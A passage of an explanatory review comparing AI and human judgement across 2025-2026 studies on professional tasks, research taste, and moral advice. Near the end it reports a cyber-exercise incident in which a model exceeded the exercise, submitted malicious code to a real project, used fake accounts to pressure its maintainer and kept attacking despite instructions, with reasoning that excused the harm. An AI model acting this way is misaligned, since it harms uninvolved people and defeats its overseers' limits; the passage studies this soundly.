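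The win rate also counts every loss equally. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, and the experts most often judged its work acceptable but not as good as the professional's. About 3% of the failures were catastrophic, meaning that using the work would have been harmful or dangerously wrong, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis. An employer who cares mainly about avoiding disasters might choose a person over a model that wins most comparisons, if people make such mistakes less often.

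More importantly, someone had already decided that each GDPval task was worth doing and had described what they wanted. That left mostly a choice of means, such as which figures to include in a report. The researchers left out tasks that need a lot of unwritten knowledge or conversation with other people. They acknowledge that in real jobs, working out the context and deciding what to work on often takes effort.

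To see how much the full description helped, the researchers shortened the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find particular data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5's work got worse, and it struggled in particular to work out the missing context. Much of what it needed was still in the files, so part of the difficulty was finding it.

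This result supports the weaker reading of the first claim, that unclear aims limit machines to some degree. It doesn't show that unclear aims limit machines at least as much as they limit people, because the researchers didn't ask professionals to work from the shortened instructions. A professional might also have chosen the wrong format without being told which one the client wanted, although outside the experiment most could have called the client to ask.

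### Insiders and skilled outsiders

Experienced employees often know things that nobody puts in the instructions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of someone who maintains a program. They know the code and may guess the cause of a fault from earlier faults. They also know their organisation's priorities, so they can decide whether a quick repair is good enough or the problem deserves a thorough one. That decision is a value judgement, and a talented newcomer may get it wrong because nobody has told them the priorities.

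METR measured how much this knowledge helps by giving problems from one of its own software projects to outside contractors and three AI models. The project's maintainers had already solved these problems in their normal work. For four of them, METR recorded how long both a maintainer and a contractor took. Three problems took the maintainers 5 minutes each and the contractors 81, 69 and 93 minutes. The fourth took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113 minutes, and the contractor's solution needed changes before the maintainers could use it. Across the four problems, the contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

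The models' results made more sense when METR measured a problem's difficulty by the contractors' times. One problem only required adding simple comments to ten files. A maintainer did it in less than five minutes, but a contractor took an hour and a half, which makes it less strange that the models failed at it in about 30 attempts. Someone who compared the models only with the maintainers would have blamed the models' ability for a gap that skilled people without the maintainers' experience also had.

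However, the contractors often had to look up unfamiliar tools and techniques, whereas the models knew these well but had trouble with the wider context of a real project. Giving both the same extra document might therefore help one much more than the other. The comparison is also very small, and its models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) are older than most of those in the other experiments.

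The same experiment shows that context can reduce disagreement. Two maintainers' scores for the solutions correlated at 0.88 to 0.91, but two contractors' scores correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6. Some of the contractors' disagreements probably arose because they didn't know what the project needed, rather than from random noise.

Even maintainers' standards are hard to determine from outside a project. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems repair real software and an automated program checks the repairs. Four maintainers from three of the software projects in the test reviewed 296 AI-written repairs and decided whether they would accept them. They would have rejected many that passed the automated check. For example, a repair might fix the problem but be badly written or break something else.

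However, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore compared the models with that 68% baseline instead of 100%.

### Whether models ask for what is missing

A judge who lacks a fact can sometimes ask for it. Asking takes time, so it is worth doing only if an answer could change the decision. The chatbot estimated that the website would bring the lunch club 10 new guests on average, with an even chance of 20 or none, and that leaflets and lifts would bring 8. If the trustees first ask the families whether they search online, there is an even chance they will learn that the website works and get 20 guests. Otherwise, they will choose leaflets and lifts and get 8. The average is 14, which is 4 more than if they chose the website without asking. If leaflets and lifts would bring in 25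 guests, asking would be pointless, because no answer could make the website the better choice.

A test of whether a model asks questions at the right times needs cases where it should ask and cases where it shouldn't. Otherwise, a model that always asks would get a perfect score, even though people wouldn't want to work with it. The test must also let the model ask questions and receive answers.

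Kilov and colleagues tested part of this ability by comparing how well models and lay people named further information that might be relevant. On the published cases, four models did better than lay people, with scores from +0.16 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to +0.22 for DeepSeek V3. On the new cases, only Gemini did better. Gemini was also one of the three models worse at identifying which of the facts they already had mattered. Perhaps this is because some questions, such as what the family thinks, make sense in almost any situation, so a model can ask them without understanding the situation at hand.

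But the questionnaire told everyone to name missing information, so it did not test whether a model would identify missing information without being told to and request it before giving advice. Kilov and colleagues say that few earlier studies examined this either. The main exception they mention is ClarifyDelphi, a 2023 system trained to ask questions about moral situations.

The other experiments gave models even less opportunity to ask for missing context. GDPval allowed one attempt at each task and no conversation, so GPT-5 could only guess at what the shortened instructions left out. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi told their models not to refuse to answer or hand the decision back. Their scenario about the solicitor whose client has missed two calls comes closest to testing whether models ask, because the right decision is to get the client's instructions first. Models rarely went wrong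 in scenarios of this kind, but in this one they were told that the solicitor had no instructions. Noticing that something is missing is harder when nothing in the text points to it. For instance, a chatbot that has never seen the funder's letter would have to think of asking whether the grant came with conditions.

### What more context would fix

Suppose a chatbot recommends the website although the grant is for kitchen equipment. The trustees could find out why by changing what they give it. If it never had the grant letter, they should add the letter to the folder. If the chatbot then changes its advice, it had lacked information. If it still recommends the website, they could show it the letter alone. If that changes its advice, it had failed to notice the letter among the other papers, and if not, it has misjudged what the letter requires.

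The contractors were slower than METR's maintainers mostly because they lacked information. They were skilled, and would presumably have become much faster after a few months on the project. Missing information probably also explains part of the gap between the maintainers and the models. GDPval suggests that when a task is well described and its files are attached, the best models now match or beat experienced professionals most of the time. On such tasks, the claim that people and machines with the same context judge about equally well looks roughly right, or somewhat underrates the machines.

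In Kilov's new cases, by contrast, the models and the lay people read the same text, which contained every important fact. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had enough information about the home that wanted a cat, but it didn't give the right details more attention than the wrong ones. The effect of raised stakes in ContextAdapt is also a problem of judgement. The models had the relevant facts, but many gave too much weight to how serious the situation was.

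Adding context can therefore supply missing information but also make it easier to overlook. A trustee who uploads the whole folder makes sure that the chatbot has the funder's letter, but the chatbot may then overlook it among the 300 pages. People also overlook things in long folders, and Sarbin's counsellors predicted grades no better than a clerk who had far less information. None of these experiments gave people and current models the same long folder, so they don't show which would be more likely to find the letter.

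## Experiments on judging which research is worth doing

Scientists often choose a research problem many years before anyone can tell whether it was worth the effort, whereas the lunch club's trustees will know within a year or so whether a new website brought in any guests. Scientists also rarely find out what the problems they turned down would have yielded. Even experts who read the same work disagree about how good it is. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites an analysis of 48 studies of journal reviewing, which found an average agreement between reviewers of 0.17, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

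Research taste is the ability to pick problems and experiments worth pursuing and to draw the right conclusions from results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) treats these as three separate abilities. Picking a problem is mostly a matter of judging which aims are worthwhile. Designing an experiment is mostly a choice of means, because the problem is already fixed. Reading a result is a judgement of fact, but the researcher also has to decide whether to drop the idea or spend another month on it. Someone can be good at one of these and bad at another, for example by running excellent experiments on an unimportant question.

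### Agreement with safety researchers

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a project from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, tested whether models can recognise the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. One question was what research would help when a defence against malicious instructions does well in tests but fails against new attacks in real use. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal.

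At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each pair's revised preferences with those of the other pair that had discussed the same proposals. Where a researcher reported strong confidence, agreement was 59% before the discussions and 68% afterwards, but across all levels of confidence it was 53% before and 49% afterwards. Discussion therefore seems to have improved agreement only when it left someone confident, and some of that gain may be luck, since the 68% is based on 65 comparisons.

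The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different factual expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In 21%, they weighted or combined importance, novelty and the chance of making progress differently. More information might not have settled these disagreements, though it would probably have settled many of the others.

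For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher had scored the two at least two points apart and was strongly confident after discussion. They treated that researcher's preference as the right answer, and estimate that other researchers agree with it 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. No other model did clearly better than guessing, and the lowest scored about 41%.

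These figures are imprecise because there were only 92 pairs. Tossing a coin for every pair would usually give a score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's score is at the very edge of that range. The human figure is also rough. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the first researcher, and treated the higher score as a preference. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The researchers also had an advantage over the models, because each had discussed the proposals with a colleague.

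Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If both of its scores come from the same test conditions, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, which is worse than guessing. The models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although they and the researchers had both been told not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Part of the gap between models and people therefore came from the models misunderstanding what the researchers wanted, rather than from poor judgement about which research was promising. On a somewhat larger set of pairs answering different questions, researchers agreed with one another 79% of the time, about ten points above Fable 5's score.

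### Learning from journals' decisions

Gong and colleagues used academic journals' decisions as their standard. They reduced published articles in eight social sciences to short pitches with the research question and theoretical framing, but not the methods, results, authors or journal. The task was to identify which of four journal tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited", had published each article. They trained small language models on thousands of pitches labelled with their tier, then tested them on newer articles. In management research, 48 journal editors and editorial board members took the same test.

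| Judge | Management pitches placed in the correct tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| 11 general-purpose models, average | 31.1% |
| Individual editors and board members, average | 36.2% |
| Best general-purpose model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| Majority vote of editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Best small model trained on journals' decisions | 59.2% |

The majority vote covers only the 89 of 120 pitches without a tied vote. Agreement among the editors and board members was 0.047, close to chance. Their seniority, confidence and familiarity with the topic did not predict their accuracy. The result resembles Meehl's comparisons of clinicians with formulas. Each editor decides erratically, but thousands of editors' decisions together contain a pattern that a machine can learn and apply more consistently than any one editor does.

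The models and the editors did not have equal context, though. The models were trained on 4,479 management pitches with the answers attached. The editors had long experience of their field but no practice at this task, and some might have improved if they had first seen a few hundred pitches with answers.

The general-purpose models look much better when they compare two pitches than when they place each pitch in a tier. They were poor at placing pitches partly because they did not know where the boundaries between tiers were, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in the same tier. When Gong and colleagues instead asked which of two pitches came from the higher tier, three leading general-purpose models were right 74% to 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Training raised another model, GPT-4.1, from 76.0% to 84.3%. Much of what the models learned from the journals may therefore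 have been where a field sets the boundaries between tiers. The editors did not try this easier version, but their ratings suggest that they roughly agreed on which pitches were better and disagreed about the boundaries.

A journal's tier is also an imperfect measure of how worthwhile an idea was. Editors accept articles after seeing the methods and results, which the pitches left out, so a model might do well by learning which topics and phrases editors at top journals prefer. Gong and colleagues reply that untrained models would then have done well too. This is unconvincing, because an untrained model might not know which phrases go with which tier until training teaches it. Their better evidence is that the trained GPT-4.1 still placed 49.2% of pitches correctly after they cut each one to a short statement of the idea. A smaller model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so it probably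 relied on the wording. Gong and colleagues also warn that models trained this way may inherit journals' preference for cautious work and established schools of thought.

*IdeaTaste*, a test by Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), also measures agreement with a community, in this case with what scientists chose to do. Six models read the research literature available in 2025 and proposed what to study next. The researchers then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what scientists in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the published work but fell far short of matching its concrete approaches.

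### Spotting a flawed design

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can tell when a planned experiment could not properly test its hypothesis. They extracted the research plans, without the results, from 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They used the ICLR reviewers' soundness scores for each paper as the standard.

| Instructions to the 12 models | Sound plans approved | Unsound plans approved | Difference |
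|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the plan | 91.8% | 74.0% | 17.8 points |
| Reject the plan unless it is clearly strong | 36.2% | 19.9% | 16.3 points |

The models approved fewer plans under the stricter instructions, but on average they were no better at telling sound plans from unsound ones. GPT-5.4 had the best balance under the ordinary instructions, approving 75% of the sound plans and 35% of the unsound ones, but it rejected every plan under the strict instructions.

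The reviewers had read the complete papers, so they may have marked some down for problems that the plans did not reveal. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the plans from the same text that the models saw. The models still approved 65% of the plans that these researchers considered unsound. But only one researcher judged each plan, and Ho and colleagues did not establish how well people do at this task. The models were therefore too lenient by the standards of these reviewers and researchers, but the results do not show whether they were more lenient than a typical scientist would be.

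The models did notice serious flaws. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound plans so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Flaws in real submissions are usually subtler.

### Directing experiments on a fixed problem

Jaffe and Sherburn scored models by the results of the experiments the models chose. In TasteVal, a model or a human expert receives a research problem and decides which experiments to run. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the programs, runs them and reports back. Because every participant uses the same agent, differences in programming skill should matter little. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one chip or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first.

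Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight problems secret, but they describe one that they left out of the test. The researcher has about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score depends on how well that model predicts good-quality text, with every language counting equally. An equal share for each language would be about 56 million tokens, but there are only 12 million tokens of Zulu. The researcher must decide whether to repeat the Zulu pages four or five times or use the space for something else, and which pages are bad enough to leave out.

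The researchers recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two tried each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated a compute multiplier, which measures how many hours of computing the expert needed for each hour the model needed to reach the same score. They compared the two attempts at the lower of their final scores, and treated the attempt with that score as having used all 40 hours. Here are two made-up problems, with the expert's final score set to 1.

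| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's final score | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Model's final score | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Score used for the comparison | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Computing the expert needed | 40 hours | 10 hours |
| Computing the model needed | 20 hours | 40 hours |
| Compute multiplier | 40 ÷ 20 = 2 | 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25 |

They combine the efficiency ratios from the problems with a geometric mean. In this example, the model was twice as efficient as the expert on one problem and a quarter as efficient on the other, so its score is √(2 × 0.25), or about 0.71. An ordinary average would give 1.13 and make the model look better than the expert.

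The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30, so it needed about 17 hours of computing to get as far as the best expert did in 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied greatly from one problem to another. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and converted the results to the experts' scale, which adds some uncertainty. They are more confident in the trend that the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

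Both sides had the same problem, data, coder and computing budget, so this is close to an equal-context comparison. The scoring favoured the experts, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared the best expert attempt on each problem with the average of six attempts by the model. They also paid the experts to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. But the experts could not use AI to help them think, and people cannot work for 120 hours without sleep.

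Fable 5.1 was more likely than the strongest experts to mistake noise for progress, because it seldom repeated an experiment. Those experts began by measuring how much the score changed when they repeated an experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. An AI system classified 540 of the models' solutions and found no component that wasn't already in the literature. The experts' solutions contained no new components either. Most of their solutions, like most of the better models' solutions, combined known methods.

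Jaffe and Sherburn also made four of the problems less clear by hiding how they would score the solutions. Opus 5.0's multiplier on these problems fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, the drops were not statistically significant, but they suggest that unclear goals make even a strong model less effective. The experts did not attempt these versions, so nobody knows whether their performance would have fallen as much.

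### Choosing before the evidence arrives

In TasteVal, a model can abandon a bad idea after one disappointing experiment. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested single decisions that a model could not revise. The researchers searched records of AI agents repairing software and doing machine learning research, and found 502 forks, or points where one direction turned out better than another. Some forks come from two attempts at the same task, one successful and one not. Others come from a single attempt in which the agent chose a bad direction, ran into trouble and switched to another. The tested model sees everything that happened before the fork and chooses a direction.

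A model gets credit only if it picks the better direction twice, once with the options in each order, so guessing scores 25%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. This isn't directly comparable to Fable 5's similar score in TASTE, where guessing scores 50%.

Accuracy depended heavily on when the deciding evidence appeared. The 14 models averaged 62.3% when the record before the fork already contained a decisive fact, but 21.0%, slightly below guessing, when the answer became clear only after substantial further work. Pan and colleagues also tested two models with more time to reason, and both scored about the same as before.

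These scores do not measure how often an agent chooses well over a whole task, because at least one agent had gone wrong at every fork. Pan and colleagues also removed questions that were easy to answer from the wording alone. The study mainly compares the models with one another and uses people to check the answers. Two reviewers who had seen what happened next agreed with the recorded answer in 170 of the 172 cases where they expressed a preference.

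Training a small model on some of the software forks raised its score from 30.0% to 47.9% on forks from tasks it had never seen. Pan and colleagues then gave the model's advice to an agent working on 41 new tasks, and the agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%. Perfect advice would have raised it to 39.0%. Some of the agent's gain may have come from being told where the important choices lay, since the advice described forks that earlier attempts at the same tasks had revealed.

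### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from how each test defines a correct answer. If a model in TASTE found a weakness that the confident researcher had missed, it would lose a point for disagreeing. In TasteVal, finding the same weakness could earn it a higher score than the expert's. But this cannot explain all of the difference, because Gong's trained models beat editors at predicting other people's verdicts, while the models in Pan's test did badly even though the correct answers came from recorded outcomes.

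It also matters whether someone has already chosen the problem. TasteVal fixes both the problem and the measure of success, so it tests only how well models design experiments and interpret results. Jaffe and Sherburn say they did not measure how well models pick problems. A newer test in political science suggests that models are weaker at picking them. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) report that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

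Fast feedback can hide poor judgement. Suppose 40% of an expert's ideas work and only 30% of a machine's do. If each can test ten ideas in a week, the expert has a 99% chance of finding at least one that works and the machine has a 97% chance, so they look almost equally good. If each has to commit two years to a single idea, the chances are 40% and 30%, and the expert's better judgement matters much more. TasteVal gives fast feedback, since scoring a solution usually takes less than ten minutes. Pan and colleagues found that accuracy fell when the evidence came late, which fits this explanation.

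Finally, experts know things about their field that nobody has written down. A safety researcher may have watched a technique fail three times in unpublished experiments, and a model reading the proposal would lack that information. The researcher's advantage would then come from private information rather than better judgement. TASTE cannot separate the two, but Gong's results suggest that models can sometimes learn such knowledge. General-purpose models did little better than chance at predicting the journals' tiers, while much smaller models did far better after learning from a few thousand past decisions. In TasteVal, by contrast, the problems were new to everyone and anyone could find out what worked by running an experiment, so an expert's unwritten knowledge was probably less useful.

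In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one of the authors draws a similar distinction between taste in research whose results are easy to check and taste in research whose results are not. The author expects models to get much better at the first kind by default, because developers can build automatic tests for it and train models to do well on them. The three-month doubling that Jaffe and Sherburn measured is therefore weak evidence about how quickly models will learn to choose a research programme that takes ten years to produce results.

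### Whether taste will stay human

In 2026, many people in the technology industry argued that taste would remain valuable after machines took over most other work. In *Why We Like Things*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Nguyen quotes the investor Paul Graham's view that when anyone can make anything, "the big differentiator is what you choose to make." Collin's *Taste Is a Moat* (2026) takes its title from the business term for a lasting advantage over competitors. Collin argues that taste comes from thousands of small lessons with real consequences, such as having to defend a choice to colleagues.

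*Good Taste the Only Real Moat Left* (2026) is more cautious. It argues that taste matters more than ever, but that someone who only picks the best of a machine's suggestions is in a weak position. People are in a stronger position, it argues, if they combine taste with knowledge of the situation and the courage to build something unusual.

*Does AI speed up research?* makes a similar case about science, comparing AI to a robot that picks apples cheaply but can reach only the low branches. According to the essay, AI probably lacks the taste to find groundbreaking ideas outside fields such as mathematics, where results are easy to check.

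Others think humans' advantage in taste will not last. Su (2026), in *"Taste" Will Not Save You*, complains that many people use "taste" to mean whatever AI cannot do yet, so its meaning shifts with every new model. Su accepts that a few people have exceptional taste but thinks most who believe they have it are wrong. *Taste Is Not a Moat* treats human taste as a temporary advantage. *Taste is a proxy for science* (2026) describes taste as judgement that nobody has fully explained yet, and predicts that machines will acquire it. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told Nguyen that language models already contain judgements of taste, which come from the criticism they learn from and from people's ratings of their answers.

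Collin is probably right that taste needs feedback, but machines can get it too. Gong and colleagues improved models by training them on journals' past decisions, and Pan and colleagues improved one by training it using the outcomes of earlier attempts. Academic careers may also provide poorer feedback than Collin thinks, since the more senior editors in Gong's study were no more accurate than the rest. *Taste is a proxy for science* seems right that machines can acquire taste, but wrong if it means that someone must explain taste first. In Gong's study, models that learned directly from examples scored 55% to 59%, while one trained to reason its way to an answer scored 40%.

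Su's claim that most people overrate their own taste fits the editors' results fairly well. It fits TASTE's results less well, because researchers who were confident after a discussion mostly agreed with people who had not taken part. The complaint about shifting definitions applies to some of the essays, but not to the argument that models still choose problems poorly, because Jaffe and Sherburn included the choice of problems in their definition of research taste from the start and said they had not tested it.

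In TasteVal, models succeeded by tuning and combining known methods, but the experts chose the same kind of ideas. To show that people are better at finding groundbreaking ideas, someone would have to compare how often people and models come up with them when both have the chance. Such ideas are rare even among scientists.

Enthusiasts have also overstated the evidence. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* concludes from an Anthropic study that human researchers' taste is no longer better than AI's. The study used sessions in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. Anthropic picked out moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked various models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which knew how the session ended, compared the suggestions with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.7's suggestion better in 50% of cases,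 and a later model's in 60%. Selecting only the researchers' wrong turns favors the models. If someone compared two equally good chess players only on moves that the first player had got wrong, the second would win most of the comparisons. The study shows that models can catch some of researchers' mistakes, but not how often they would make mistakes where the researcher was right.

In the evidence from 2026, models matched or passed experts at directing experiments on a set problem with quick results. This counts against the view that humans will stay better at research taste as a whole. The evidence better supports the narrower view that people are still better at choosing the problem, although TASTE is small and tested models that Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced.

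One argument for letting people choose research problems applies even if AI would choose better ones. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Mohseni (2026) argues that an essential aim of science is lasting human understanding of the world in the service of human ends. People should therefore hand a research task to AI only if scientists can still explain, defend and challenge the resulting claims, and accountable people still decide which questions matter and what the findings mean. A laboratory following this advice could let a model design its experiments, but its scientists would still choose the problems.

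## How AI value judgements work out in use and how people receive them

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the questions and supplied the facts. Outside the laboratory, people ask whatever they like, such as whether their partner is treating them badly, and nobody checks that the model has enough information to answer. Two studies of conversations with Anthropic's Claude models give some idea of what value judgements the models make in ordinary use and how often people leave the judgement to them.

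### Values in ordinary conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) sampled 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's response depended heavily on interpretation and not just on facts. To protect users' privacy, they had a language model read each conversation and list the "values" in it, meaning considerations about what is good or important that seemed to shape the response. For example, if a user complains that their job doesn't suit them, advice to try to reshape the role counts as valuing personal agency, and advice to use it to build new skills counts as valuing professional growth. People who checked a sample of the lists found 98.8% of them accurate.

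The model found 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness, professionalism and transparency, which describe how to do a job well and say little about which jobs are worth doing. Many others appeared mainly in certain kinds of task. To measure this, Huang and colleagues compared how often a value and a task occurred together (O) with how often they would do so by chance (E):

(O − E) / √(E(1 − p)(1 − q))

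Here p is the task's share of all the values recorded, and q is the value's share. Suppose the model records 10,000 values, of which 500 come from relationship advice and 200 are "healthy boundaries". By chance, the two would coincide 10 times. If they coincide 60 times, the formula gives 50 / √(10 × 0.95 × 0.98), or about 16.4. The researchers counted anything above 4.33 as significant, a strict threshold because they were testing so many pairs. In the actual data, "historical accuracy" scored 24.55 in discussions of controversial historical events. "Healthy boundaries" in relationship advice and "human agency" in discussions of the ethics of technology were also well above the threshold.

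Claude's values also varied with the user's. It supported the user's values in 43% of the conversations, suggested another perspective in 7% and resisted in 5%. In most of the rest, there were no values to respond to. When Claude was supportive, it often expressed the same value as the user. When users valued deception, usually while trying to get around its safeguards, it tended to respond with honesty and preventing harm.

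These results fit the view that Claude adapts its judgements to the context, but they are weaker evidence for it than they may seem. A model that recommended healthy boundaries to everyone with a relationship problem would produce a very strong association, even if it ignored the details of each couple's situation. Researchers would need to compare its advice to people with similar problems and see whether it changed when a relevant fact changed. Huang and colleagues also leave open whether Claude repeated users' values because it understood their aims or because it was flattering them. They point out that Claude models did the labelling and may have overidentified helpfulness in other Claude models' work.

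### Users who hand over the judgement

Some users want a verdict more than help reaching one. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such users in 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025. They used a language model to grade how much each user left moral judgements to Claude.

| Level | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
| None | Claude helps the user clarify their own values and offers several perspectives |
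| Mild | The user sometimes asks what Claude thinks but keeps the final say |
| Moderate | The user regularly asks Claude to rule on right and wrong, such as whether they are a good person |
| Severe | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude, for instance by trusting nobody else's ethical guidance |

The researchers analysed 7,883 conversations at the moderate or severe level, about one in 190 of the total. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe. At those rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have between 10,000 and 100,000 severe ones.

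Sharma and colleagues found that users most often wanted Claude to judge somebody they knew, and next most often their own behaviour. They asked questions such as "am I wrong" and seldom argued with the answer. In some severe cases, Claude called a user's partner manipulative or abusive and told the user to leave. The researchers also looked for users who let Claude distort their beliefs or make personal decisions for them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle reached the moderate level on at least one of the three measures, compared with less than 1% of those about software. People therefore seem to hand over their judgement most when Claude has heard only one person's account.

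Users also seem to like the result. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those at the moderate or severe level got a thumbs-up more often than average. This matters because developers use people's ratings to train models. Sharma and colleagues also tested a program that scores answers for use in training. It sometimes gave a higher score to the answer that took more of the judgement away from the user, even though it had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

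None of these figures is an error rate. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and that a model therefore risks harming users when it replaces their judgement with its own, even if the aim is to help. They accept that deferring to someone is not always bad, as when a patient relies on a doctor. If a user's partner is abusive, advice to leave may be the best advice the user ever gets, and the thumbs-up may be deserved.

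Neither study shows whether Claude judged worse than a person would have, because neither compared its replies with what a human adviser would have told the same user. A friend might also have taken the user's side, or might have met the partner and known better. Researchers could make the comparison by giving counsellors the same messages.

The records also stop at the end of each conversation. Sharma and colleagues found no user who had clearly adopted a value judgement at odds with their own values, but they could have detected one only if the user had said so in the same conversation. In 0.018% of conversations, they did find signs that people had acted against their values. For instance, some users sent a message that Claude had written for them, then came back to say they regretted it and that it hadn't sounded like them.

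### Giving the right answer and acting on it

A model that gives good advice may not follow it when it acts for itself. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise in a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses on its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 attempts, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

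Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. They gave the model a summary of its work up to the point where it was about to act, and added statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. With about four added statements, the model usually said, when asked, that going ahead would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With 16, it still went ahead every time they let it continue. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

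The model had the facts and could apply the right norm to them when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training in good conduct may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. They also found evidence of what they call motivated reasoning. The model often concluded, for poor reasons, that the maintainer was part of the simulation. For example, it took the project's instruction file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants.

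The question itself may also have helped, because asking whether an action would harm a real person points to the feature that matters. Kilov and colleagues found that identifying this kind of feature was the hard part for some models. The models that Järviniemi and colleagues examined reasoned explicitly about real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of the attempts in which they attacked.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, perhaps partly because it was more aware that it might be in a test.

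People also do things they would call wrong if asked. No people took part in these experiments, so the results can't show whether machines do this more than people do. But the results do limit what can be learned from the experiments on everyday norms and moral advice, which recorded only what models answered, not what they did. A chatbot that correctly tells the lunch club's trustees to get the funder's permission might still order the website without that permission if the trustees told it to have the site running by Friday.

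### Trust and influence

When people don't know who wrote moral advice, they tend to rate a model's at least as highly as a professional columnist's. Knowing that the advice came from a machine changes what they think of the adviser. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with a total of 2,604 people. In the first, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom read dilemmas such as whether to divert poisonous gas away from six hospital patients into a room where it would kill one soldier. They then read a recommendation from either a human expert or an AI adviser. Some advisers recommended the sacrifice for the utilitarian reason that it would have better consequences overall, while others rejected it because killing is wrong.

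In a study by Simon Myers and Jim Everett, a human and an AI gave the same advice for the same reasons, but participants trusted the AI less and were less willing to rely on it again. They would also blame someone more for following the AI's advice. The difference in trust remained after the researchers accounted for whether participants agreed with the advice. Even those who agreed with the AI were less confident that they would agree with it next time.

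People may have some reason for this, since the study described the human as an expert with extensive training and the AI as drawing on the latest advances in machine learning, and people have more experience with trained experts than with AI advisers. In dilemmas where the victim's death was the means of saving the others, participants also put less trust in advisers, human or AI, who recommended the sacrifice. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, people found a warm chatbot more trustworthy when little was at stake, but were more impressed by a competent one when the situation was serious.

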